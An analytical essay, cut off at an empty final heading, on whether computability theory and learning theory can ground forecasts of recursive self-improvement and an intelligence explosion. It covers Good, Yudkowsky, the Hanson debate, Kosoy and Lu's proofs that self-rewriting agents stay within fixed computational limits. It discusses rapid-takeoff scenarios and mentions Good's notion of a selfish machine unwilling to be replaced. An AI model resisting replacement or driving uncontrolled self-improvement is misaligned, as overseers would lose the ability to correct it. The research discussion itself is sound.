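# Can forecasts of recursive self-improvement rest on computability theory and learning theory?

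## What forecasts of self-improvement claim, and the formal ideas used to test them

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself or its successor, including the ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this process makes ability grow very fast, or on some accounts ever faster. People have forecast an intelligence explosion since the 1950s, mostly using informal arguments. Two branches of mathematics seem relevant to these forecasts. Computability theory studies which questions a program can answer given unlimited time and memory. Learning theory studies how much experience a learner needs before its answers become reliable.

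The statistician I. J. Good made the argument more than once. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he imagined putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". His most cited version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

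Most of the argument for an intelligence explosion follows from defining the machine as one that outperforms people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is such a task, so the machine would be better at it than people are. Since people managed to build the first one, a better designer should be able to build a better machine. An explosion also requires better machines to keep coming, and to come quickly, and neither follows from the definition.

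Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, shifted attention from what a machine produces to how the machine itself works. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) used the name "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The important distinction is between an improver and the material it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement, as opposed to strong self-improvement, in which the gains feed back into the improver itself. He did not think this feedback guaranteed speed. One round of improvement might enable a second but not a third, and human programmers would probably do nearly all the work in the early stages.

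*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey, expresses the same distinction in symbols. It writes one round of improvement as X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾), where X⁽ᵏ⁾ is version k of the thing being improved, Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ is feedback on how well it does, and I⁽ᵏ⁾ is the improver, which proposes changes and picks among them. Improvement is recursive when the improver is among the things that change. If X is a chatbot's instructions and I is a fixed script that tries new wordings, the chatbot may get better every week, but the improvement is not recursive because the script gets no better at finding wordings.

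### Possibility, continuation and speed

Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion makes three claims. The first is that improvement is possible, meaning that some system can produce a better version of itself or a better successor. The second is that improvement continues through many rounds and reaches a much higher level. The third is that it is fast in calendar time. The usual definitions state all three in one sentence. The community encyclopedia of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines an intelligence explosion by "fast, consistent returns" on a machine's work on its own cognitive powers, over an extended period. The same entry distinguishes a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one by speed alone. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry combines two of the claims: once an agent can improve its ability to improve, each step is supposed to yield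 exponentially more improvements than the last.

Repeated self-improvement does not have to produce unlimited or rapid growth in ability. Suppose ability starts at 1, the first gain is 1/2, and each later gain is half the one before. Ability keeps rising, to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, but never reaches 2. If the gains instead shrink more slowly, to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, ability eventually passes any level. It passes 10 at generation 12,367, counting the starting system as the first. That takes a little over a thousand years at one generation a month, but less than three and a half hours at one generation a second. A forecaster who wants to predict a date therefore needs to know how long each generation lasts as well as how much ability it adds.

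*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a case closer to real software: an optimising compiler, which rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20 per cent on the first pass, 3 per cent on the second, and nothing after a few more. (These figures are illustrative.) The first two passes together give about 24 per cent and later ones add little, so the compiler can improve itself but cannot keep doing so.

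In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later described a slow case of his own. He set aside the objection that an explosion is impossible in principle and asked how much a machine gains by reinvesting its earlier gains in its own cognition. In the scenario he named the "intelligence fizzle", an amount of work w returns only log(w). With base-ten logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the return to 3.0013, and another round changes it by less than a millionth. He contrasted the fizzle with a "combustion", with returns just above break-even, as in the world economy, and an "explosion", with returns far above it.

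J. S. Hall, writing on self-improving AI, supposes that humans can, given enough time, build an artificial intellect equal to their own. That intellect could then build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit.

### Three kinds of self-improving system

Good's ultraintelligent machine designs other machines. Good (1962) had also considered that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Current forecasts add a third arrangement, in which a whole company improves.

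A self-rewriting program edits its own code and then runs the edited version. For example, an AI agent that writes software might change the script that controls how it searches files, then use the new script on its next task. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), existing systems of this sort change their text prompts, their stored memories and skills, the model's numerical weights, or the code that surrounds the model.

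In successor training, the old system can stay unchanged while it writes training code, prepares data, runs trials and produces a new model, perhaps with a quite different design. In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that a model might train its successor end to end within a year or two, at first probably as a demonstration with a model below the frontier.

In an accelerated research organisation, AI systems write code and run experiments while people may still choose the direction, and the quantity of interest is the whole organisation's pace. METR, an independent evaluator, studied this from inside the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR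 estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Yampolskiy classes teams of people and machines as "indirect" recursive improvement, but adds that this isn't really *self*-improvement while the scientists themselves remain unenhanced.

Current forecasts are mostly about AI systems that train their successors and organisations that AI speeds up. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a runaway loop that starts when AI systems speed up AI research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress a great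 deal of progress into a single year. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes a scenario in which copies of AI researchers add the equivalent of millions of staff and help build better successors, compressing years of progress into months or less.

Much of the formal work models a program that rewrites itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a program p and a proposed update as another program q. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) models an agent whose changeable parts include its problem-solvers, its stored data and the code that does the improving. A company also buys chips, hires people and collects new data, so anyone applying a result about programs to a company first has to decide which of these belong inside the system and which count as outside help.

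### The formal tools

**Programs and the universal machine.** A program is a finite string of symbols, and any such string can stand for a whole number. Moser and colleagues treat each agent, meaning the files that hold a trained model and the code that runs it, as one very long number p. They write φₚ(x) for the output of program p on input x, so if p doubles its input, φₚ(3) = 6. A universal machine can run every program, given the program's text and its input. An ordinary laptop would be one if its memory were unlimited. A question is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer, however long that takes. Perfect play in chess is computable because the rules allow only finitely many games, although no computer could work through them all.

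**The halting problem.** The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it. Even a single case can be hard to decide. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose a program checks the odd numbers in order and stops at the first perfect one. If it is still running after a year, we have learned very little about whether it will ever stop. To see why no program can decide every case, suppose a program H always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

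A program can succeed in a weaker sense at predicting whether another program halts. It first guesses "runs forever" and switches to "halts" if the other program stops. This guess changes at most once and ends up right, but nobody may know when it has settled. Questions that a program can answer this way, with finitely many changes of guess, are called limit computable.

An **oracle** is an outside source of answers that a program may consult. Theorists use oracles to compare resources, without suggesting that anyone could build them. An oracle for the halting problem would settle the question about odd perfect numbers in one query. Lu writes 𝒞(A) for the set of yes-or-no tasks that programs can decide with help from a resource A, and A ⊕ E for the resources A and E pooled. Lu writes A′ for the halting problem of programs that consult A. No program can solve A′ by consulting A alone, so for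 every oracle there is a stronger one.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a tiny K, since a one-line program prints it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the string.

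K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, is limit computable but not computable. Starting from a program that prints x, one can run all the shorter programs side by side and record the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x. K is an appealing measure for studying whether a machine can build something more complex than itself. John von Neumann believed that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, but he never found an exact definition of the complexity he meant. Zhang and colleagues suggest K as a possible stand-in, but do not assume that it gives a single scale for language models.

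Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. For example, fruit might spoil above some unknown temperature. A learner sees temperatures drawn at random, each labelled "spoiled" or "sound", and sets its cut-off at the lowest temperature labelled "spoiled". It can err only on temperatures between the true cut-off and its own. Its error rate can exceed 5 per cent only if no example fell in the band just above the true cut-off that holds 5 per cent of cases. The chance that 90 examples all miss this band is 0.95⁹⁰, just under 1 per cent. So 90 examples are enough for 95 per cent accuracy with 99 per cent confidence, provided that future cases come from the same source as the examples.

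Choosing its own questions can sometimes help a learner a lot, but the learner can also waste them. In an example from Lu, a teacher secretly picks some of the last three binary digit positions. The learner asks about a number, and the teacher says whether that number's digits in the picked positions contain an odd number of ones. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 (001, 010 and 100) tests each position separately and settles the rule for every number. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) leaves two possible rules, because the first two answers already determine the third.

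**Regret** measures how much worse a learner does than the best strategy in some comparison class. Suppose one slot machine pays a coin on 60 per cent of pulls and another on 50 per cent. Over 1,000 pulls, always using the better machine would yield 600 coins on average. A learner that averages 570 because it spends some pulls finding out which machine is better has an expected regret of 30. If its regret over a million pulls is only 1,000, its average regret has fallen from 0.03 coins per pull to 0.001. Regret depends heavily on which strategies the comparison class includes. If a third machine pays on 90 per cent of pulls but the class leaves it out, the learner is still compared with someone who always uses the 60 per cent machine.

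In the standard picture of an agent and its environment, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and perhaps a reward, and the agent acts again. For a coding agent, the action might be to run a test, the observation an error message, and the reward a point when every test passes. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI belongs to this setting. Unlike a pull on a slot machine, an action here can change everything that comes after it, as when the agent deletes a file it will need later. This makes regret harder to define, because regret compares the agent with a better strategy, and a strategy that kept the file would have faced a different environment from then on.

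## The argument that forecasts need formal foundations, and the case against it

A forecaster can do without all this mathematics by measuring how fast AI has improved and extending the curve. The case for formal foundations starts from the worry that the curve will stop being a good guide once AI systems do the research. Its premises are as follows:

1. Researchers of roughly fixed ability produced the trends of the past.
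2. Self-improvement changes the ability of the researchers.
3. So nobody can safely extend those trends without a model of how ability produces further ability.
4. Such a model has to come from a theory of learning and agency.

Premises 1 to 3 are Yudkowsky's, from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but premise 4 is not his. The people who come closest to it want a mathematical theory of agents for a different purpose, to make AI safe.

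### Trends and their causes

People have made every known technology with brains of about the same size and design. Yudkowsky grants that humans may have kept evolving over the past ten thousand years, but thinks the changes are too small to matter here. The number of researchers has grown enormously and their tools have improved, but premise 1 concerns only the minds of the people using the tools. A laboratory that wants more thinking done can hire more people, but it can't hire someone with a brain three times the usual size. An AI system could use its gains to build a larger, faster or better designed mind.

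To get from there to premise 3, Yudkowsky borrows an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. The Phillips curve describes how unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and vice versa. Governments therefore seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the data came from a time when the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down, and employers and workers had formed their expectations accordingly. When the bank let inflation rise to cut unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. By the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that a relation observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy, because the people whose behaviour produces it will respond to the change. He wanted economists to model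 what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists call this part of a model its microfoundations.

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had charted the trend continuing unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the trend wouldn't change once such minds existed. In an off-the-cuff reply, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve as fast as the minds working on them got better.

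If human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, consider what happens when the engineers themselves run on those chips. Their first doubling takes 18 months, after which they think twice as fast and need only 9 months for the next, then 4.5, and so on. These times add up to at most 36 months, by which point chip speed has passed every finite level. Yudkowsky thought this showed the direction in which the trend would break, though he did not believe it as a prediction, since physical limits would intervene.

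Kurzweil suggested that each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last. If so, engineers whose own speed doubles each time would complete every doubling in 18 months. But human engineers, whose speed stays the same, would have needed 18 months for one doubling, 36 for the next and 72 for the one after that, whereas the doubling time under Moore's Law stayed roughly constant. Yudkowsky concluded that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also imply, wrongly, that progress with human engineers had been slower than exponential.

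This reply has a gap, because chip makers didn't hold their effort constant. If the workforce had doubled every 18 months, the record would fit Kurzweil's suggestion perfectly. Yudkowsky knew that Intel had put in exponentially more researcher-hours and money, and answered that computing power had grown faster than the investment. If the workforce had instead doubled every 36 months, each doubling of chip speed would have taken about 1.41 times as much work as the one before, and a fixed team running on its own chips would get through all the doublings in about 61 months instead of 36. The forecast therefore depends on how much work each doubling takes, which a graph of chip speed over time doesn't show. This is good support for premise 3.

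### Hanson's rule: test near, apply far

The economist Robin Hanson had disputed this way of reasoning with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson agreed that a forecaster needs some abstraction to get from past cases to a new one, but he objected to inventing one for the occasion. He argued that new theories are very easy to make up, and that the distant future, where nobody can check them, is "just the wrong place to try new things". When companies asked him whether prediction markets could forecast distant events, he said yes, but told them to test the markets on questions that would soon have answers.

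Hanson preferred abstractions from the study of economic growth, which researchers had spent decades testing on real economies. He grouped the arrival of AI with earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He used the pattern of those jumps to forecast an economy that would double every week to month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later, milder version, in which a transition of about a decade leads to an economy that doubles every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years today.

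Some psychological evidence supports Hanson. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall last year's date than if they imagine this year's trips to the shops. Estimating from similar past cases is called the "outside view". Yudkowsky replied that this year's shopping is very like last year's, whereas a self-improving AI differs from farming more than the earlier cases differ from one another. People who took the outside view also disagreed about which cases were similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose the great economic transitions, and someone in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", none of which has come true.

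Part of the dispute is about what counts as testing an abstraction. Yudkowsky took an example from growth theory, in which new ideas come from combining old ones. If inventors combine ideas three at a time, 100 ideas offer 161,700 combinations. The theory then uses only the claim that there are more possible ideas than people to explore them. Historical data may support that claim, but they would support it equally well if ideas came from somewhere else. The data therefore don't test the theory's account of where ideas come from, which is the part that matters if machines are going to have the ideas.

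Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers. In the model, machine labour gets cheaper over time, but no workers think faster than people. Hanson answered that economists normally start with a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed of thought. Yudkowsky replied that these factors do not substitute for one another, since nine women can't have a baby in one month and a hundred programmers can't do in one year what one could do in a hundred years. If he is right, a well-tested abstraction can combine factors that are about to start changing separately.

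Hanson's stronger objection was to Yudkowsky's evidence. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution met no diminishing returns in making brains cleverer, partly because a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson called this far from sufficient. He was right, because one comparison between two species is weak evidence about a whole curve. Yudkowsky also conceded during the debate that no mathematics would predict the course of a fast takeoff in numbers, because real life would include too many jumps and bottlenecks. In 2013 he still hoped only to answer coarser questions, such as whether reinvested gains would sustain themselves. Premise 3 therefore gives a forecaster a good reason to trust the old curve less, but a much weaker reason to trust any particular replacement.

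Others have since made objections like Hanson's. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo claimed that Yudkowsky's early writing relied too much on one very powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in practice. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson's main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions. He suggests checking abstractions against examples, and against related abstractions where they overlap. He exempts mathematical inference because it is precise and reliable. His criticism therefore applies to a theorist's claim that a mathematical agent represents a real AI system, but not to proofs about the agent.

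### Whether the model must come from a theory of learning

Yudkowsky did not hold premise 4. He thought that describing how an AI system reinvests its gains was more like existing economics than existing problems in computer science, since a rational system would compare ways of improving itself and choose those that gave the most improvement for the resources used. Forecasters have mostly taken the same approach. Eth and Davidson use a simple economic model in which better AI researchers speed up progress while software improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises models inspired by economics for making growth towards infinity in finite time look too easy, and emphasises the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Its analysis is also mathematics about growth and needs no theory of how a machine learns.

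The strongest advocate of such a theory is Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy 2023) describes a programme for building a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy is concerned about systems that build detailed models of the world and use them to plan for the wrong goals. The solution she envisages is an agent that plans in the same way for the right goals. On this view, any fundamental question about agents matters to alignment, even if nobody can yet say which accident the answer would prevent.

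One such question concerns traps, which are actions whose consequences an agent can't undo. Learners commonly find out what an action does by trying it, which is a poor method if the action might be a trap. Kosoy notes that once traps are possible, finding the best behaviour becomes intractable even when the agent has only a few simple environments to consider, and it is no longer clear what learning well would mean. She is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether it will arrive in time.

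Kosoy argues for formal foundations in alignment, and the argument doesn't carry over to forecasting. A proof that an agent will keep its original goals however fast it improves would be a major advance for safety, but it wouldn't help a forecaster predict how fast the agent will improve, because it holds at every speed. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports theoretical work for safety reasons. Its *Learning Theory* points out that a model can do well on the measure used in training and still act unsafely in a different setting.

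The missing model should describe what Yudkowsky calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". One could try to write this model down directly by fixing a period of, say, one year and defining an agent's successor as the most capable agent it can build in that time. An agent that can't build a better one counts as its own successor. Starting from any agent, this definition gives a line of successors along which ability never falls.

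The definition requires that ability never fall, but it fits both gains that grow every year and gains that shrink to nothing, so somebody still has to find out which kind occurs. The answer may differ between subjects. An AI system can play any number of chess games inside a computer, but to cure a disease it will probably have to wait for laboratory experiments, which thinking harder won't necessarily speed up. The definitions do have some use, since they make clear that an experiment should hold fixed the time and resources each generation has for building the next.

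### A warning from computability theory

Computability theory has misled people about AI before. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that a program could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from this that human mathematicians must do something that no program can. Wyeth (2025), in *Paradigms for computation*, asks how such deep and correct theorems came to be so misleading about machines, which now do original mathematics.

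Wyeth's answer is that recursion theory, the older name for computability theory, left out learning. It encouraged people to think of a program as a fixed list of instructions working alone in a dark room. Mathematicians choose which axioms to explore partly from their experience of the world, and a computer with access to cameras or the internet can learn from experience too. Wyeth first considers whether logicians simply thought of inputs as too small, but a universal machine accepts whole programs as input, so that can't be quite right. The likelier omission is the study of methods that usually work and sometimes fail. (Wyeth mentions E. Mark Gold, who studied language learning in the 1960s, as an exception in spirit.)

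A commenter on the essay offered a simpler explanation, which seems better: Gödel's theorem rules out a program that proves *every* truth of arithmetic, but human mathematicians don't do that either, so a machine can match them without doing it. Similarly, an uncomputable task limits self-improvement only if self-improvement requires that task.

Wyeth knows of no convincing explanation from learning theory of why neural networks do well on cases outside their training data, though the theory ought to be the remedy because it allows for occasional failure. A standard result applies when a learner chooses among N rules and picks one that fits all m of its training examples. With 99 per cent confidence, the rule's error rate on new cases from the same source is at most (ln N + ln 100)/m. A small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to 2^16,000,000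 rules. If it fits 60,000 labelled images, the upper limit on its error rate is about 18,500 per cent. This limit is useless, since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, even if the network in fact misreads only one new image in a hundred.

Researchers call such bounds vacuous, and another commenter on Wyeth's essay thought the theory's bounds were generally vacuous for realistic machine learning. The commenter blamed the theory's focus on the worst case, and hoped for more from theories in which learners favour simple rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, add a further difficulty because long training produces a model that can itself learn new tasks from the text it is given. Wyeth also cites a theorem by Shane Legg that no simple method can learn well in general.

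Wyeth is somewhat more hopeful about proving how training arrives at networks that generalise than about explaining how any finished network works. The first problem matters more to forecasters, who need to know how much ability a given amount of training produces but don't need to know how the network works inside. But Wyeth suspects that failure on the second problem will delay progress on the first. Under premise 4, forecasters would have to wait for a model that learning theory can't yet supply, even though economics already has rough ones.

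### From ideal agents to real systems

A more modest hope is that theory could rule out some of those rough models, but its results would have to apply to real systems. The field of agent foundations studies agents in general, mostly through mathematics. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defends the field's practice of working without experiments. Turing developed the theory of computation without experiments, and Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's day could have done the same if they had seen the need.

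One commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and complained of its "persistent failure" to connect ideal models with real systems. Altair replied that the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that no such theory exists yet. Altair has worked on the problem for more than three years and would not be surprised to need a few more. Another critic pointed out that humans and today's language models can both be studied now, and saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about future machines if it gave no insight into either.

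Defenders of the field cite ideas that began in pure thought, including Turing machines and information theory. Critics answer that scientists kept the successful ones only after testing them against evidence. The history supports both claims but doesn't show how to tell in advance which untested theory will succeed.

Wyeth offered the best candidate for a link between the theory and real systems. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. It considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Wyeth predicted that language models would do reasonably well at the same kind of prediction, using only the examples in their prompts and no extra training, and reports in the discussion of Altair's post that they do. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, though, and the prediction doesn't imply anything about how much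 better the next model will be or how soon it will arrive.

### What a theorem needs in order to inform a forecast

A theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions, at least closely enough for the conclusion to hold. In the halting problem, a false assumption does little harm. Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input has about 10^301 possible states, so an observer could in principle find out whether it ever halts by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. In practice nobody could wait that long. A false assumption matters more when a theorem about a program with no outside input is applied to a company that buys data and runs experiments, because new information from outside can change the conclusion completely.

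The theorem must also concern a quantity that matters. Yudkowsky gives the example of defining self-improvement as a rise in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated, deterministic system. One can then prove that improvement grows no faster than the logarithm of time, because the system's later state can be computed from its starting state and the number of steps it has run. A trillion steps add at most about 40 bits, plus a small overhead. But a machine might design a new drug in those trillion steps without breaking the limit. The proof is sound, but it bears on whether an intelligence explosion is possible only if powerful inventions require a large rise in Kolmogorov complexity, a claim Yudkowsky calls "blatantly false".

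Finally, the bound has to be tight enough to exclude something a forecaster might otherwise believe. Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, can need about 500 billion comparisons for a million items in the worst case, but it averages about 25 million on a randomly ordered list. Anyone who planned a computer system around the worst-case figure would buy far more hardware than they needed.

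Even a trivial theorem can rule out a forecast. If every generation of AI needs a training run of at least two months, and each run must finish before the next begins, then at most six runs fit in a year, so a hundred generations in a week is impossible. Evidence on whether real AI systems have such a minimum has to come from the people who train them.

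## What rewriting its own program cannot change about a machine

Some malicious programs rewrite their own code while they run, to hide it from antivirus software. Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey (2009), in *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, showed how to turn any such program into an ordinary one whose code never changes. The ordinary program can be an interpreter that stores the malicious program's current code as data and carries out its instructions one at a time. When an instruction would change the malicious program's code, the interpreter changes that data.

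The same argument applies to an AI agent that rewrites itself. If every rewrite is a computable step, one fixed program can simulate the agent through all its rewrites, so the agent can decide only questions that some fixed program can decide.

Lu proves this for agents that can also consult an outside resource A. The agent's complete state sₜ at step t contains all its code and data, including the evaluator that judges new versions and the improver that proposes them. Each step follows a rule sₜ₊₁ = Tᴬ(sₜ), where Tᴬ may consult A. The improver can replace itself at any step, because a universal machine can write a new improver as text and then run that text.

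Suppose that, for some task D, the agent eventually stops with the correct yes-or-no answer on every question x. A simulator can then decide D too, by setting up the starting state for x, applying Tᴬ until the agent stops, and copying the answer. So D belongs to 𝒞(A), the set of tasks that programs can decide with help from A. The number of times the agent rewrites itself can be arbitrarily large and can vary from question to question, because the simulator needs no limit in advance.

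The choice among versions has to be computable as well. If the question is whether one particular program ever halts, either a trivial program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Someone who could pick the right one for every program would have solved the halting problem, but the information would come from the person picking. So when people choose which version of an AI system to keep, their choices count as an outside resource.

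### Outside help and trained models

If the agent can also consult a second resource E, such as a database or a teacher, the same proof shows that its tasks lie in 𝒞(A ⊕ E). This class is larger than 𝒞(A) only if E supplies answers that no program could work out from A. Connecting a pocket calculator to a laptop doesn't enlarge the laptop's class, because the laptop could do the sums itself. But a stronger E can extend what an agent can decide without any change to the agent's code. For example, a program that forwards every question to E and returns the reply can decide whatever E decides.

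However often the agent rewrites itself, it can't decide A′, the halting problem for programs that consult A, because A′ lies outside 𝒞(A).

Training doesn't help either, because a trained model is a finite file, and a programmer can copy any finite file into the text of a longer program. Suppose a company trained a model on correct answers to the halting problem for a million programs. The model might store all million answers, but so could a program with a million-entry table, and neither would be guaranteed to answer correctly for every other program. Lu concludes that no fixed file takes a program outside 𝒞(A), however people obtained the file. This result doesn't cover a model that keeps consulting a teacher. It also doesn't cover an endless series of files, one for each size of question, because choosing the right files might require uncomputable information.

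No benchmark could show that a system had left 𝒞(A), because a benchmark produces finitely many answers, and a program can always store those in a table. Lu proves that any such set of answers is consistent with both a task inside 𝒞(A) and a task as hard as A′. Deciding between them would require a proof about how the system works.

### Answers that settle without notice

An agent can solve more tasks if it may keep revising its answers, since the halting problem is limit computable. By a classical theorem, an agent with resource A can eventually settle on the right answer for exactly the tasks in 𝒞(A′).

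The agent may be unable to tell when its answer has settled. If a computable rule always stopped it at a moment when its current answer was right, following that rule would decide the task in the ordinary way, so the task would already be in 𝒞(A). Developers often stop once a score has stayed the same for several rounds. That rule is computable, so an agent that uses it stays inside 𝒞(A), and on some tasks it will stop too early.

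Limits can also be nested. To find out whether a program halts on every input, one can check whether it halts on all inputs up to n within t steps. For each n the answer settles as t grows, and these settled answers settle in turn as n grows. Tasks with two nested limits are those in 𝒞(A″), where A″ is the halting problem for programs that consult A′. An agent called Metaⁿ builds new layers of problem-solving code on top of old ones. Each layer finishes after finitely many steps, so even a thousand layers add no nested limits and leave the agent in 𝒞(A).

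### When a learner can dismiss its teacher

For some tasks, an agent can know that it has finished. Lu's example with the last three binary digits of a number is one. The positions are worth 4, 2 and 1, and the teacher replies "odd" or "even" according to how many ones a number has in the secretly chosen positions. Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher replies "odd", "even" and "odd". Two sets fit these replies:

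| Question | Binary digits | Reply if the set is {2} | Reply if the set is {4, 1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | odd | odd |
| 5 | 101 | even | even |
| 6 | 110 | odd | odd |
| 1 | 001 | even | odd |

The reply about 3 means that the set contains exactly one of positions 2 and 1. The reply about 5 means that it contains either both or neither of positions 4 and 1. The question about 6 added no information, because 6 has a one exactly where 3 and 5 differ. A question about 1 identifies the set.

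The learner now knows the rule for every whole number and no longer needs the teacher. Fewer than three questions would not always have been enough, because two replies can distinguish only four of the eight possible sets. The learner has gained a real ability, but it remains within 𝒞(A) because each of the eight rules was computable from the start.

The learner can safely stop here only because it knows that nothing except the last three digits matters. Lu proves that no single method can provide this kind of knowledge for every program that computes such digits. To see why, suppose there is a fourth position whose digit for the number x is 1 if some program P has stopped by step x and 0 if it hasn't. If P never stops, the fourth digit is always 0 and three questions are still enough. If P stops at step one trillion, the fourth digit is 1 for every number from one trillion up. If the teacher's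 set includes the fourth position, a learner that ignores it will then get all of those numbers wrong.

Suppose some method could always produce a sufficient list of questions. One could then run P for as many steps as the largest number on the list. If P hadn't stopped by then, it never would, because if it stopped later, the list would have had to include a number with a 1 in the fourth position. The method would therefore solve the halting problem. In particular cases, such as that of three ordinary digits, people can still prove what a learner needs to know.

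Lu also tested what happens when a learner relies on a rule of thumb. The numbers had d binary digits, with d equal to 8, 12 or 16. In one version, 90 per cent of the examples came from a fixed quarter of all the numbers and 10 per cent came from the whole range. A dismissal counted as bad if the learner would afterwards make errors on more than 2 per cent of examples. Each rule faced 600 tasks, with these results:

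| The learner dismisses the teacher after | Teacher dismissed | Bad dismissals, out of all tasks | Average labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| d random examples | 100% | 65.3% | 12 |
| 2d random examples | 100% | 33.8% | 24 |
| its predictions stop changing | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 |
| it passes a test on 252 fresh examples | 88% | 0% | 1,033 |
| random examples happen to cover everything | 76% | 0% | 29 |
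| d questions known to be enough | 100% | 0% | 12 |

Waiting for predictions to stop changing failed in about a third of tasks. A learner's predictions can stop changing once it has learned the quarter of the numbers that comes up most often, even if it has the wrong rule for the rest, and it then makes errors on 5 per cent of examples. When only 1 per cent of examples came from the whole range, the same mistake caused errors on 0.5 per cent, so it no longer counted as bad. But a learner that waited for random examples to cover everything now dismissed its teacher before the limit of 4d examples in fewer than 5 per cent of tasks.

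These are toy tasks with a perfect teacher and no language model, so the percentages don't carry over to real agents. The comparison between 12 examples and 1,033 still shows how many fewer examples a learner can need if it knows the structure of its task. In a second experiment, Lu let the learner rewrite its own list of questions by trying 64 random changes at a time. A safeguard replaced wasted questions, and every list then took exactly d replies. Rewriting the list could help the learner cover the common numbers sooner, but it couldn't reduce the total number of replies.

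### Whether closure implies a ceiling on growth

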